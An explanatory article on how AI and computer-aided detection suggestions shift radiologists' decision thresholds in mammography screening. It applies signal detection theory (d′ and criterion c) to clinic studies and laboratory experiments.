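# How AI suggestions shift human decision thresholds in diagnosis and screening

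## How signal detection theory separates discrimination from threshold

AI systems for medical imaging search X-rays, mammograms or CT scans for signs of disease and show a clinician the results. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) describes the usual system in breast screening, which marks suspicious areas, gives each a score, commonly from 1 to 100, and also scores the whole examination. When such a system is used as decision support, a radiologist still looks at the images and makes the decision. The AI's output can help the radiologist tell diseased patients from healthy ones, or it can change how much evidence the radiologist wants before calling a scan abnormal. Signal detection theory, a statistical framework for decisions on uncertain evidence, measures these two effects separately.

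Suppose a radiologist reads two mammograms with advice from an AI. The first, from a healthy woman, shows a faint density that is only overlapping tissue and falls a little short of what the radiologist would normally act on. The AI flags it, and the radiologist recalls the woman for further tests. This is an over-call, a healthy case called positive. The second shows a small cancer that would normally be just enough for a recall, but the AI clears the scan and the radiologist lets it pass. This is an under-call, a diseased case called negative. Both errors fit what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. But the term doesn't specify how the errors came about. The radiologist may have looked less carefully, or may have seen just as much as usual but changed how suspicious a scan had to look to justify a recall.

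### Two curves and a threshold

The evidence for disease that a reader sees in a scan varies in strength. Gommers treats this strength as a continuous probability of malignancy, from clearly normal to clearly malignant. The evidence is mostly strong in women with cancer and mostly weak in women without it. Plotting how often each strength occurs gives a bell-shaped curve for each group, and the curves overlap because some cancers look like normal tissue and some normal tissue looks like cancer.

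A reader must turn this continuous quantity into a yes or a no, and does so by setting a threshold, usually without noticing. The reader calls a case positive if the evidence is above the threshold and negative if it is below. Because each patient is either diseased or healthy, there are four possible outcomes: true positives, false negatives, true negatives and false positives. Sensitivity, called the hit rate (H) in signal detection theory, is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls positive. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative. The false-positive rate (F) is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls positive, so specificity is 1 − F.

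With a more liberal threshold, which lies further to the left, the reader acts on weaker evidence and so catches more cancers but also recalls more healthy women. A more conservative threshold lies further to the right and reduces both rates. Moving the threshold does not change the curves. The distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the reader's discriminability, written d′ ("d prime"). It measures how well the reader tells diseased from healthy cases, regardless of the threshold.

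Psychologists usually call d′ "sensitivity", but in medicine sensitivity is H, which moves with the threshold. If a radiologist starts recalling nearly everyone, medical sensitivity approaches 100% while d′ stays the same. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) avoided the word because of this ambiguity in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, a study of radiologists looking at mammograms. "Discriminability" is a safer name for d′ because it leaves "sensitivity" with its medical meaning.

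### The two formulas

Nobody can observe the curves directly. What a study can count is H and F, and two formulas recover the quantities of interest from them. Raat and colleagues give both:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that proportion of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

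To see why the formulas work, suppose that both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is at t. Then z(H) is the distance from t up to the peak of the diseased curve, and z(F) is the distance from t to the peak of the healthy curve, which is negative when that peak lies below the threshold. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels t and leaves the distance between the peaks. Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the peaks. This is the criterion, c, the measured value of the threshold. It is zero when the reader leans neither way, negative for a liberal threshold and positive for a conservative one.

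A reader with a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold at the midpoint has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.77 each. Lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation raises sensitivity to 0.89 and reduces specificity to 0.60. Raising it from the midpoint by the same amount gives a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.89. Each pair of values is an operating point, and d′ is 1.5 at all three. Someone who looked only at sensitivity might therefore mistake the rise from 0.60 to 0.89 for a large improvement in discrimination.

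Plotting sensitivity against F for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold moves a reader along the curve, while increasing discriminability moves the reader to a higher curve. Researchers can trace the whole curve for one reader by asking for graded ratings. Raat and colleagues had radiologists rate mammograms from 0 to 100, then counted ratings above 10 as positive, then ratings above 20, and so on up to 90, which gave nine operating points from a single set of readings. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. An area of 0.5 means chance performance, 1 means perfect discrimination, and a d′ of 1.5 corresponds to about 0.86.

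Raat and colleagues cite earlier work in which readers reached a d′ of about 1 after seeing a mammogram for a quarter of a second, and 1.9 when they could look freely in a laboratory. Figures from the Dutch screening programme allow a rough estimate for routine practice. Gommers reports that the programme screened 874,391 women in 2024, recalled 20,002 of them and found 6,303 cancers, and that about 2,200 more cancers a year are found within two years of a negative screen. These figures give a sensitivity near 0.74 and an F near 0.016, and therefore a d′ of about 2.8 and a c of about 0.75. Some of the later cancers were invisible or absent at screening, and two radiologists read every examination, so these values describe the programme more than any individual reader. The c is clearly conservative, as expected where cancer is rare. Radiologists in the United States recall about 10% of women,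 and Gommers attributes part of the difference to screening practice and to fear of being sued over a missed cancer. A reader's threshold reflects how serious they think each kind of error is, and no single value is correct for everyone.

Because z has no finite value at 0 or 1, researchers cannot compute d′ for a reader who catches every cancer in a small test set. They therefore either add a small constant to the counts or pool data from several readers.

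### Overall and output-dependent shifts

An AI could shift a reader's threshold in two ways. In an overall shift, the reader becomes more liberal or more conservative about every case, regardless of the AI's output. For instance, a reader who comes to see the AI as a safety net might become more conservative overall. In an output-dependent shift, the reader lowers the threshold for cases that the AI flags and raises it for cases that the AI clears. An output-dependent shift would produce errors like the over-call and the under-call in the two mammograms above.

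Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, report what looks like an overall shift in threshold, though not in medicine. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. In the three groups that received a recommendation from the AI, c was lower than in the unaided group by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.21, so these people needed less evidence to accept a theme. Neither their d′ nor their overall accuracy differed significantly from the unaided group's. A further group could explore the AI's evidence but got no recommendation, and its c was close to the unaided group's. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but the same c, so knowing more did not protect them from the shift.

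The standard account of threshold shifts that depend on an aid's output is the contingent criterion model of computer-assisted detection, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985. As Bartlett and McCarley (2017) describe it in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, the aid gives its judgement first, and the person then adopts a liberal threshold after a "yes" or a conservative one after a "no". The person's own evidence and d′ do not change.

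Bartlett and McCarley tested this on students at Flinders University in Australia, who judged whether a speckled image contained more orange or more blue with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. In each of three experiments, the students' c was about 1.3 lower after the aid answered "orange" (which the analysis treated as "yes") than after it answered "blue". This shift was large and in the direction the model predicts, but smaller than the ideal. Two later studies also found that people fell short of the ideal, and by the most with highly reliable aids. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* compared aids of 60%, 85% and 96% reliability, and *Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied reliability and task difficulty among 127 people.

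### A worked example

An example shows how an output-dependent shift affects the usual statistics. The reader with a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold at the midpoint reads 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy cases. Without AI, this reader calls 773 of the diseased cases and 227 of the healthy ones positive.

The reader now works with an AI that has a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.89. We assume the AI's errors are independent of the reader's, so the cases it gets wrong are no harder than any others for the reader. The AI flags 870 of the diseased cases and 110 of the healthy ones, and clears the other 130 diseased and 890 healthy cases. The reader lowers the threshold by 0.5 for flagged cases and raises it by 0.5 for cleared ones.

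For flagged cases the reader's H is 0.894 and F is 0.401. For cleared cases H is 0.599 and F is 0.106. The pooled rates are averages of these, weighted by how often the AI flags or clears each kind of case, as in the formulas of *Online Supplement 1* to *Leaving money on the table*:

H = 0.87 × 0.894 + 0.13 × 0.599 = 0.856

F = 0.11 × 0.401 + 0.89 × 0.106 = 0.138

The reader now catches 856 of the diseased cases and wrongly calls 138 of the healthy ones positive, so both error rates have fallen. Pooled d′ has risen from 1.5 to about 2.15, calculated as z(0.856) − z(0.138), and pooled c is almost unchanged at 0.01.

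Yet the reader is no better than before at telling diseased cases from healthy ones. The gain comes entirely from the AI's information, which the reader uses to choose a threshold. Leniency towards flagged cases adds few false positives because hardly any of those cases are healthy, and strictness towards cleared cases misses little disease because few of them are diseased. If the AI had been no better than chance, the same two shifts would have lowered pooled d′ to about 1.33. The pair still does worse than the AI would have done alone, since the AI's sensitivity of 0.87 and specificity of 0.89 give a d′ of about 2.35. A larger shift in threshold would have improved this reader's results.

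A rise in pooled d′ therefore reflects the reader and the AI together, and doesn't show that the AI improved the reader's own discrimination. Pooled c can mislead too. In the example it hardly moves, although the reader has changed the threshold on every case. If the reader instead lowers the threshold by 0.5 for flagged cases and leaves it unchanged for cleared ones, pooled c is −0.24, which looks just like a mild overall shift. Benk and Miller's participants may have become more willing to accept any theme, or they may have shifted more towards the AI's "yes" than towards its "no". A single c for each group is consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires separate figures for each AI output.

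### Sorting by what the AI showed, and sorting by whether it was right

Computing d′ separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong is a natural but misleading way to study how the AI's mistakes affect people.

In the example, the AI was right when it flagged a diseased case or cleared a healthy one. For those cases, the reader's H is 0.894 and F is 0.106, so d′ appears to be 2.5. The AI was wrong when it cleared a diseased case or flagged a healthy one. For those cases, H is 0.599 and F is 0.401, so d′ appears to be 0.5.

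| Cases | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, reader alone | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1.5 | 0 |
| All cases, with AI | 0.86 | 0.14 | 2.15 | 0.01 |
| AI right | 0.89 | 0.11 | 2.5 | 0 |
| AI wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AI flagged | 0.89 | 0.40 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| AI cleared | 0.60 | 0.11 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

Sorting the cases by the AI's output recovers the values built into the example, with d′ at 1.5 throughout and c half a unit above or below zero, depending on that output. The rows for "AI right" and "AI wrong" alone would falsely suggest that wrong AI output had removed two-thirds of the reader's ability to tell disease from health, and that the threshold had not moved at all.

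This is no accident of the chosen numbers. The two sorts use the same four rates and pair them differently, and it follows from the formulas that

d′(AI right) − d′(AI wrong) = 2 × [c(cleared) − c(flagged)]

whatever the four rates happen to be. A gap in d′ between right and wrong AI output therefore carries no information beyond the gap in c between cleared and flagged cases. It is that gap, doubled and under another name. Had Bartlett and McCarley sorted their students' answers by whether the aid was right, the difference of 1.3 in c would have turned into a difference of about 2.6 in apparent d′. The disguise works in the other direction as well: if a reader really did discriminate better among flagged cases than among cleared ones, sorting by AI correctness would present this as a difference in c.

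How researchers group the answers can determine which psychological explanation the data seem to support. In a face-matching experiment, Fysh and Bindemann had found that people made more mistakes when a pair was wrongly labelled "same" or "different", and suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces, which should lower d′. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested this with 376 volunteers in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, grouping the answers by the label shown. For pairs labelled "same", d′ was 1.24 and c was 0.05. For pairs labelled "different", d′ was 1.38 and c was 0.27. The confidence intervals overlapped for d′ but not for c, and a control group without labels had a d′ of 1.39. Howard and colleagues concluded that the labels had moved the threshold without changing discrimination.

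Their published rates can also be grouped by whether the label was right. Volunteers accepted 72% of the true matches and 25% of the false ones under a "same" label, and 66% and 17% under a "different" label. Grouped this way, the rates give a d′ of about 1.54 for right labels and 1.09 for wrong ones, which would have looked like decent support for the attention theory. The pairs with wrong labels were no harder than the rest, because each pair of faces carried the "same" label for half of the labelled groups and the "different" label for the other half.

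Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reports d′ separately according to whether the aid was right. The aid was computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious areas on images before today's AI systems, and the readers were briefly trained students. Discriminability was highest where CAD was correct and lowest where its mark was in the wrong place, which Kunar took to mean that a correct mark made people better at telling cancer from non-cancer. That may well be right, because a box drawn around a tumour tells the reader where to look, which a bare "same" or "different" does not, and so gives real evidence to a reader who would otherwise have missed the tumour. But a moved threshold would push d′ in the same direction, so we can't tell from the ranking how much of the difference came from better detection.

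In the worked example, the reader finds 77% of cancers when reading alone and 60% of those that the AI clears. The missed cancers harm patients whether the reader's threshold or discrimination changed. Sorting cases by whether the AI was correct is therefore a good way to count the harm done by wrong AI output, as long as the results are reported as sensitivity and specificity. But a d′ calculated from those rates should not be interpreted as the reader's ability to distinguish cancer from its absence.

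The same symbols sometimes have different meanings. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct AI advice as the signal and incorrect advice as the noise. Discriminability then measures how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. A negative c means a general readiness to accept advice, so it cannot be compared with a radiologist's c for calling cancer.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

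Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy that makes people tend to agree with the aid will produce a difference in c between its outputs, so this difference alone does not prove that a threshold moved. If the reader from the example keeps the same threshold but copies the AI on a random 30% of cases, H becomes 0.84 and F becomes 0.46 for flagged cases, giving a c of −0.45. For cleared cases, c is +0.45. These are almost the values that a genuine shift of 0.5 produced. Copying can be distinguished from a threshold shift because it lowers d′ from 1.5 to 1.1 within each group, since the reader's own evidence does not affect the copied decisions. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, compared the two explanations on a task with numerical readings. In the best-fitting model, people sometimes moved the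 threshold by too little and sometimes just deferred to the aid. The result may be much the same for a radiologist's patients, but the distinction matters when designing a remedy, because advice about where to set a threshold will not help a reader who has stopped consulting the image.

The example assumes that the reader and the AI make independent errors, which is probably false for most medical images. Howard and colleagues suspect that in face matching the same features mislead people and algorithms, and a cancer hidden in dense tissue may well be difficult for both. When errors are correlated, the healthy cases the AI flags tend to look suspicious to humans too, and the cancers it clears tend to be subtle. A reader who had never seen the AI's output would therefore already show a lower c on the flagged cases than on the cleared ones. A study can separate this difference from the AI's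 effect on the threshold by comparing readings of the same cases with and without AI, or by presenting every case under both labels, as Howard and colleagues did. Correlated errors also mean that the AI adds less new information, so pooled d′ rises less than the example suggests.

The formulas hold exactly only if the two bell curves are normal and equally wide. Researchers can check this by plotting z(H) against z(F) for a range of thresholds, which should give a straight line with a slope of 1. Raat and colleagues got curved lines from their mammogram ratings, which suggests that the evidence was not normally distributed. If the widths differ, moving the threshold alone changes the measured d′. For example, if the diseased curve were a quarter wider than the healthy one, a reader's measured d′ of 1.35 would fall to 1.25 if the reader lowered the threshold by 0.5, and rise to 1.45 if the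 reader raised it by 0.5. A difference of about 0.1 in d′ is therefore weak evidence that discrimination has changed.

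## Older computer-aided detection in mammography clinics

Computer-aided detection (CAD) was the first software widely used to advise radiologists on screening mammograms, and researchers found that its users made both over-calls and under-calls. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for mammography in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, was paying for it by 2002. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that 74% of mammograms were read with CAD in 2008.

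### The marks and the reading rule

CAD searched a digitised mammogram for two signs of cancer, clusters of tiny calcium deposits and dense masses, and marked any place that resembled one. The marks were meant to draw the radiologist's attention to spots they might otherwise miss. The radiologist still decided whether each spot was cancer.

Nearly all the marks that computer-aided detection (CAD) placed on mammograms were false. In *In CAD We Trust?*, Yeager works through the numbers with Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago. A four-image examination had two false marks on average. Among 1,000 women, about four have cancer, and a radiologist may miss one of the four. CAD therefore made about 2,000 false marks for each mark that could reveal a missed cancer. If marks on all four cancers are counted, the ratio is still about 500 to one. Radiologists in a trial by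 Freer and Ulissey rejected 97.4% of the marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*.

According to that review, the FDA required radiologists to interpret the mammogram before seeing CAD's marks, and not to dismiss a suspicious finding because CAD hadn't marked it. A radiologist who follows both instructions, and looks as hard as before, can use CAD only to add recalls, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate can rise but not fall. This means c can move only in the liberal direction. Freer and Ulissey had radiologists record one decision before seeing the marks and another afterwards. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, and the number of cancers found rose by 19.5%. But a design like this can hardly detect a cancer missed because of CAD, since radiologists record their unaided decision before they see the marks.

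### Recall and detection in American clinics

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice, published in 2007. His team used records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of American mammography registries, on 222,135 women screened at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted CAD during that time. Their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could easily be chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. The team estimated that CAD led to 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found.

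A later comparison from the consortium's registries covered digital mammograms from 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% with and 91.4% without, and the recall rate was 8.7% with and 9.1% without. None of these differences was significant. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, however, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Applying the formulas for d′ and c to these rates gives the following values.

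| Readings | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven adopting facilities, before CAD | 0.804 | 0.098 | 2.15 | 0.22 |
| Seven adopting facilities, after CAD | 0.840 | 0.128 | 2.13 | 0.07 |
| Digital, all radiologists, without CAD | 0.873 | 0.086 | 2.51 | 0.11 |
| Digital, all radiologists, with CAD | 0.853 | 0.084 | 2.43 | 0.16 |
| Digital, the 107 radiologists, without CAD | 0.896 | 0.104 | 2.52 | 0.00 |
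| Digital, the 107 radiologists, with CAD | 0.833 | 0.093 | 2.29 | 0.18 |

In the seven facilities that adopted CAD, the radiologists' decision threshold (c) fell by 0.15 while their discriminability did not change, so they moved along one ROC curve. They started out more conservative than the 36 facilities that never used CAD, whose c was 0.13, and ended up more liberal, so the shift does not look like an unusually strict group drifting back to normal.

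Fenton's team nevertheless concluded that CAD had made readings less accurate, because the area under their fitted ROC curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without. Yee, in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*, attributes the loss to the software's false positives. A drop that large should also appear in d′, but it doesn't. Adjusting for differences between patients and radiologists doesn't resolve the conflict. After adjustment, CAD multiplied the odds of a correct call by 1.46 for women with cancer and by 0.68 for women without. The product is 0.99, so the gain and the loss cancel at the decision to recall or not. The fitted curve also uses the radiologists' finer grades of suspicion, and the fall in area probably comes from those or from the fitting. Only 156 women in the CAD group had cancer, so the data can't settle much either way. The confidence interval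 for sensitivity in that group alone allows a d′ anywhere from 1.9 to 2.4.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* provides a clearer example of movement along a curve. In the study, 19 radiologists read 120 old examinations, including 31 from women whose cancers were found only after a negative screen. With CAD, the radiologists called 42.1% of the cancers, compared with 32.2% without it, and recalled 23.9% of the healthy cases, compared with 16.9%. All 19 recalled more with CAD. Their d′ was 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it, while c fell from 0.71 to 0.45. The radiologists could have found as many extra cancers without CAD by being less strict.

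Fenton's team studied the question again with far more data in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Journal of the National Cancer Institute, 2011), which covered 684,956 women and 90 facilities, 25 of which adopted CAD. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, specificity at the adopting facilities fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and recall rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, while sensitivity did not change. Health Imaging reports that specificity rose from 91.1% to 91.3% at facilities that never used CAD, so a general trend towards more recalls cannot explain the fall in specificity at the adopting facilities. The adjusted odds ratios were 0.87 for specificity and 1.06 for sensitivity. For a radiologist who starts with a sensitivity of 80% and the adopting facilities' original specificity, these ratios correspond to a d′ about 0.04 lower and a c about 0.05 lower, which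 is a third of the threshold shift in the earlier study.

The digital mammograms suggest the opposite. With CAD, the 107 radiologists were more conservative and also on a worse curve. The fitted curves for the digital data were also worse with CAD, with a partial area of 0.84 compared with 0.88 without it. This evidence is weaker than the number of women suggests, because the 107 radiologists read only 12% of their examinations without CAD, and the confidence interval for the sensitivity odds ratio, 0.29 to 0.97, only just excludes no effect. They may also have used CAD on harder cases. Still, a radiologist who followed the FDA's rule and searched as carefully as before should not have missed any more cancers because of CAD.

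### Cancers that CAD left unmarked

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested whether radiologists miss cancers because CAD leaves them unmarked, which clinic records of missed cancers don't show. They chose 60 examinations, 30 of them with cancer. CAD had marked the cancer correctly in ten of the 30 cancer cases, marked only the wrong places in eleven and marked nothing in nine. Twenty British film readers, most of them radiologists, read the set with CAD. They had used the same software in an earlier trial, where it missed about a third of cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds.

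These readers, who used CAD, caught so few cancers that Alberdi and colleagues gave the same films to 19 other readers without it. For cancers that CAD had not marked, the readers with CAD were right in 21% of readings, compared with 46% for the readers without it. Six of the 19 unaided readers recalled one cancer and four recalled another, while no reader with CAD recalled either.

The published rates for healthy cases make it possible to compute d′ and c separately for marked and unmarked examinations. Marked examinations include those with marks in the wrong place.

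| Examinations | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked, readers without CAD | 0.46 | 0.12 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| Unmarked, readers with CAD | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Marked, readers without CAD | 0.77 | 0.13 | 1.88 | 0.19 |
| Marked, readers with CAD | 0.66 | 0.08 | 1.83 | 0.49 |

On unmarked examinations, the readers with CAD had a much more conservative threshold (c differed by 0.54) and a lower d′. Part of the loss in d′ may come from cancers that could not be seen on the films. Experienced readers who knew the cancers' locations judged that six of the 30 were probably invisible, and four of those six were unmarked. Without them, the rates are 33% with CAD and 54% without. The gap in d′ then halves to 0.16, but the gap in c is still 0.46.

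More surprisingly, the readers with CAD were also stricter about marked examinations, by 0.31. The software may have made them more conservative about everything, or they may have been a stricter group from the start, since Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two conditions at random. Subtracting 0.31 from the shift for unmarked examinations leaves about 0.24 that is specific to them. The contrast of 21% with 46% therefore probably overstates the effect of the missing marks, though its direction is what we would expect if readers' thresholds shifted with the software's output.

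Alberdi and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. Readers may have searched less thoroughly when they saw no marks, which would lower d′. Or they may have noticed something doubtful and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance that it was harmless, which would raise c. The earlier trial gives some support to the second mechanism, because when readers had been unsure about a healthy case without CAD, their decisions with CAD tended to move closer to "no recall".

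### Which readers CAD helped

In that earlier trial, 50 readers each examined 180 cases both with and without CAD. On average, CAD made no significant difference. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the trial's 60 cancers to see whether opposite effects had cancelled out in the average. They scored each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without CAD, and each reader by unaided sensitivity minus unaided false-positive rate. They then used regression to estimate how CAD changed the chance of a correct recall for each combination of reader and cancer.

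CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered the sensitivity of the six best readers by 14.5 points on the 15 difficult ones. It had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the difficult ones, where a good reader's judgement mattered most.

Six readers is a small sample, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the results. Readers selected for a high unaided score would also tend to do a little worse the next time, with or without software, but that alone would be unlikely to explain the whole drop. The six caught about 40% of the difficult cancers unaided and the other 44 readers caught 29%, so a fall of 14.5 points took the best readers below the others' unaided rate. A more serious limitation is that the analysis covers only sensitivity. Without the matching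 false-positive rates, it can't show whether the best readers became stricter or saw less. When Povyakalo and colleagues compared correctly and incorrectly marked cancers directly, neither group showed a significant effect, so the role of the missing marks is uncertain.

### Rival explanations for CAD's poor record

If the problem was too many false marks, radiologists should have become more liberal about recall, since acting on even a few of those marks means recalling more healthy women. Their d′ need not fall if they act on marks mainly where the image already looks suspicious, but it will fall if they act on marks regardless of the image. The results from the seven facilities and the 19 radiologists fit the first pattern well.

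Nishikawa's explanation is that radiologists stop taking CAD marks seriously after dismissing thousands of useless ones. He told Yeager that an audit of missed cancers would almost certainly find some that CAD had marked and the radiologist had ignored. If radiologists distrusted CAD completely, it would change neither c nor d′, which is close to the overall digital results. But opposite shifts for marked and unmarked findings could also leave the pooled c almost unchanged. Distrust also cannot explain why recalls rose in the early clinics, or why sensitivity fell among the 107 radiologists.

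If readers over-rely on CAD, they should adopt a more conservative threshold wherever CAD places no mark, and their d′ should also fall if they stop searching. This is consistent with Alberdi's findings on unmarked cancers and perhaps with the results for the 107 radiologists, but it doesn't explain the rise in recalls at the seven facilities.

The studies offer little support for the idea that radiologists first followed up the marks too readily and later learned to ignore or rely on them. Fenton's team found the same pattern in 2007 after excluding each facility's first three months with CAD, and excluding each radiologist's first year did not change the digital results. More likely, these explanations apply to different readers and findings at the same time. The clinic studies cannot test this because they did not sort examinations by what CAD had marked.

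CAD also had defenders. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* cites Matthew Gromet's review of 231,221 mammograms, in which CAD improved sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. It also quotes the objection that Fenton's 2011 data came from film and that newer software made fewer false marks. The digital comparison also found no benefit, which largely answers that objection. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a randomised trial of 31,057 women in which, as Yee reports, one reader with CAD performed about as well as two readers. That result is useful to a programme short of radiologists, but it doesn't isolate CAD's effect on the reader's threshold, which would require a comparison with the same reader without CAD.

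### Differences from current AI

CAD marked places on the mammogram but did not assess the examination as a whole. In the set that the 19 radiologists read, it marked 73 of the 89 healthy examinations, so the presence of a mark was almost worthless as evidence of cancer. Current systems give scores, so a radiologist can respond differently to a weak flag and a strong one. A low score for the whole examination also indicates that the woman is probably healthy, which CAD never did.

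Both kinds of output from an accurate system justify a larger change in the radiologist's threshold than CAD's marks did. But that accuracy also makes wrong results more persuasive, particularly a wrong all-clear. CAD's clinical record is therefore a poor guide to how well radiologists perform with current AI. Later screening trials have measured that performance directly.

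## Laboratory experiments that measured both discrimination and threshold

Clinic records rarely show where CAD placed its marks, and they omit cancers that nobody found. In a laboratory, researchers can plant the cancers and place the marks, so they know the right answer for every image and can calculate d′ and c for each kind of mark. Psychologists at the University of Warwick have done this with mammograms, and Benk and Miller used a similar approach with their word puzzles. All the participants were volunteers without medical training. They could view a thousand images at a time, which few radiologists have time to do, but the size of an effect on them may be a poor guide to its size in a clinic.

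### Pasted cancers and red boxes

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) introduced the mammogram task in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*. In the later experiments, the researchers pasted four real cancers onto healthy mammograms at random places and used red boxes to stand in for CAD's marks. After a short training session, volunteers pressed one key if they thought an image contained a cancer and another if not. They never had to point to the cancer.

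The researchers wanted cancers to be fairly rare, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Kunar cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. According to one explanation, the multiple decision model, people stop searching sooner when targets are rare and also need more evidence before reporting one. Needing more evidence is a conservative shift in the criterion c, and it happens without any AI.

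The experiments used the following mixes of images.

| Image | Box | Number at 10% prevalence | Number at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | On the cancer | 60 | 60 |
| Cancer | Somewhere else | 20 | 20 |
| Cancer | None | 20 | 20 |
| Healthy | Random place | 225 | 25 |
| Healthy | None | 675 | 75 |

At 10% prevalence, only one box in five was on a cancer. The boxes were still informative, since 26% of boxed images contained a cancer, compared with 3% of unboxed ones. A sensible participant would therefore have needed less evidence to report a cancer in a boxed image, while expecting most boxes to be wrong.

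### Boxes at once, on request or after a first answer

Kunar tested whether the timing of the boxes matters, using 10% prevalence throughout. In Experiment 1, 20 students read 1,000 images with boxes that appeared automatically with the mammogram. For another 1,000, they first answered alone and could then ask for CAD and change their answer. They asked for it on only 34% of these images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer.

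With automatic boxes, the students missed 26% of cancers, compared with 32% when CAD was on request. They gave false alarms on 30% of healthy images, compared with 17%. From these averages, the formulas give a d′ of 1.17 and a c of −0.06 for automatic boxes, and a d′ of 1.42 and a c of 0.24 for boxes on request. The automatic boxes seem to have made the students more liberal.

Kunar reports that c was higher with automatic boxes (p = 0.05), which indicates a more conservative threshold, and that d′ did not differ. The average of each person's c can differ from the c calculated from average rates, but automatic boxes also came with significantly fewer misses and significantly more false alarms, which is what a more liberal threshold means.

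A possible explanation is that the second experiment's data were analysed twice, once with a participant missing. Experiment 2 used a different comparison from Experiment 1 and produced the opposite result for misses, yet its statistics for d′ and c are nearly the same. The two ways of presenting boxes were compared for correct, misplaced and absent boxes, in that order. For c, the t values (differences relative to their variability) were 0.73, 3.65 and 1.62 in Experiment 1 and 0.92, 3.82 and 1.76 in Experiment 2. For d′, they were 1.85, 1.56 and 0.41 in Experiment 1 and 1.82, 1.81 and 0.42 in Experiment 2. Only the raw data could confirm this explanation, but the miss and false-alarm rates of Experiment 1 are safer to rely on than its d′ and c.

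Even those rates may partly reflect careless searching. According to Kunar's footnotes, 13.9% of the responses in Experiment 1 took less than 200 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to have searched the image. Kunar discarded them, along with all the data from one student who had answered that quickly on most of the on-request images, but students who rushed some answers may not have looked carefully before giving the others.

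When students asked for CAD, they gave more false alarms on healthy images that CAD had boxed than when the boxes appeared automatically. They probably asked about images that already looked doubtful, so this doesn't show that a box is more persuasive when people request it.

Experiment 2 compared boxes that appeared automatically with boxes that always appeared after a first answer, much as the FDA's rule requires in clinics. Kunar encouraged the 20 students to search properly, and this time discarded only 1.1% of responses. The students missed 21% of cancers when the boxes appeared after their first answer and 29% when the boxes appeared immediately, while false alarms did not differ significantly. Nearly all the benefit came from images with a box in the wrong place. When the box was on the cancer, students did slightly worse with the later box, missing 11% of cancers compared with 6%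 with the immediate box.

In this experiment c was lower when the boxes came second (p = 0.05) and d′ was the same. Kunar calls this puzzling, because a more liberal threshold should have produced more false alarms. It probably did, because if average d′ stays the same while average c falls, average z(H) and z(F) must both have risen by the same amount. The rise in false alarms could easily have been too small to detect in the raw rates, particularly on unboxed healthy images, where the difference came close to significance (p = 0.08). Kunar's conclusion that the later boxes did not increase false alarms is therefore less secure than the conclusion that they reduced misses.

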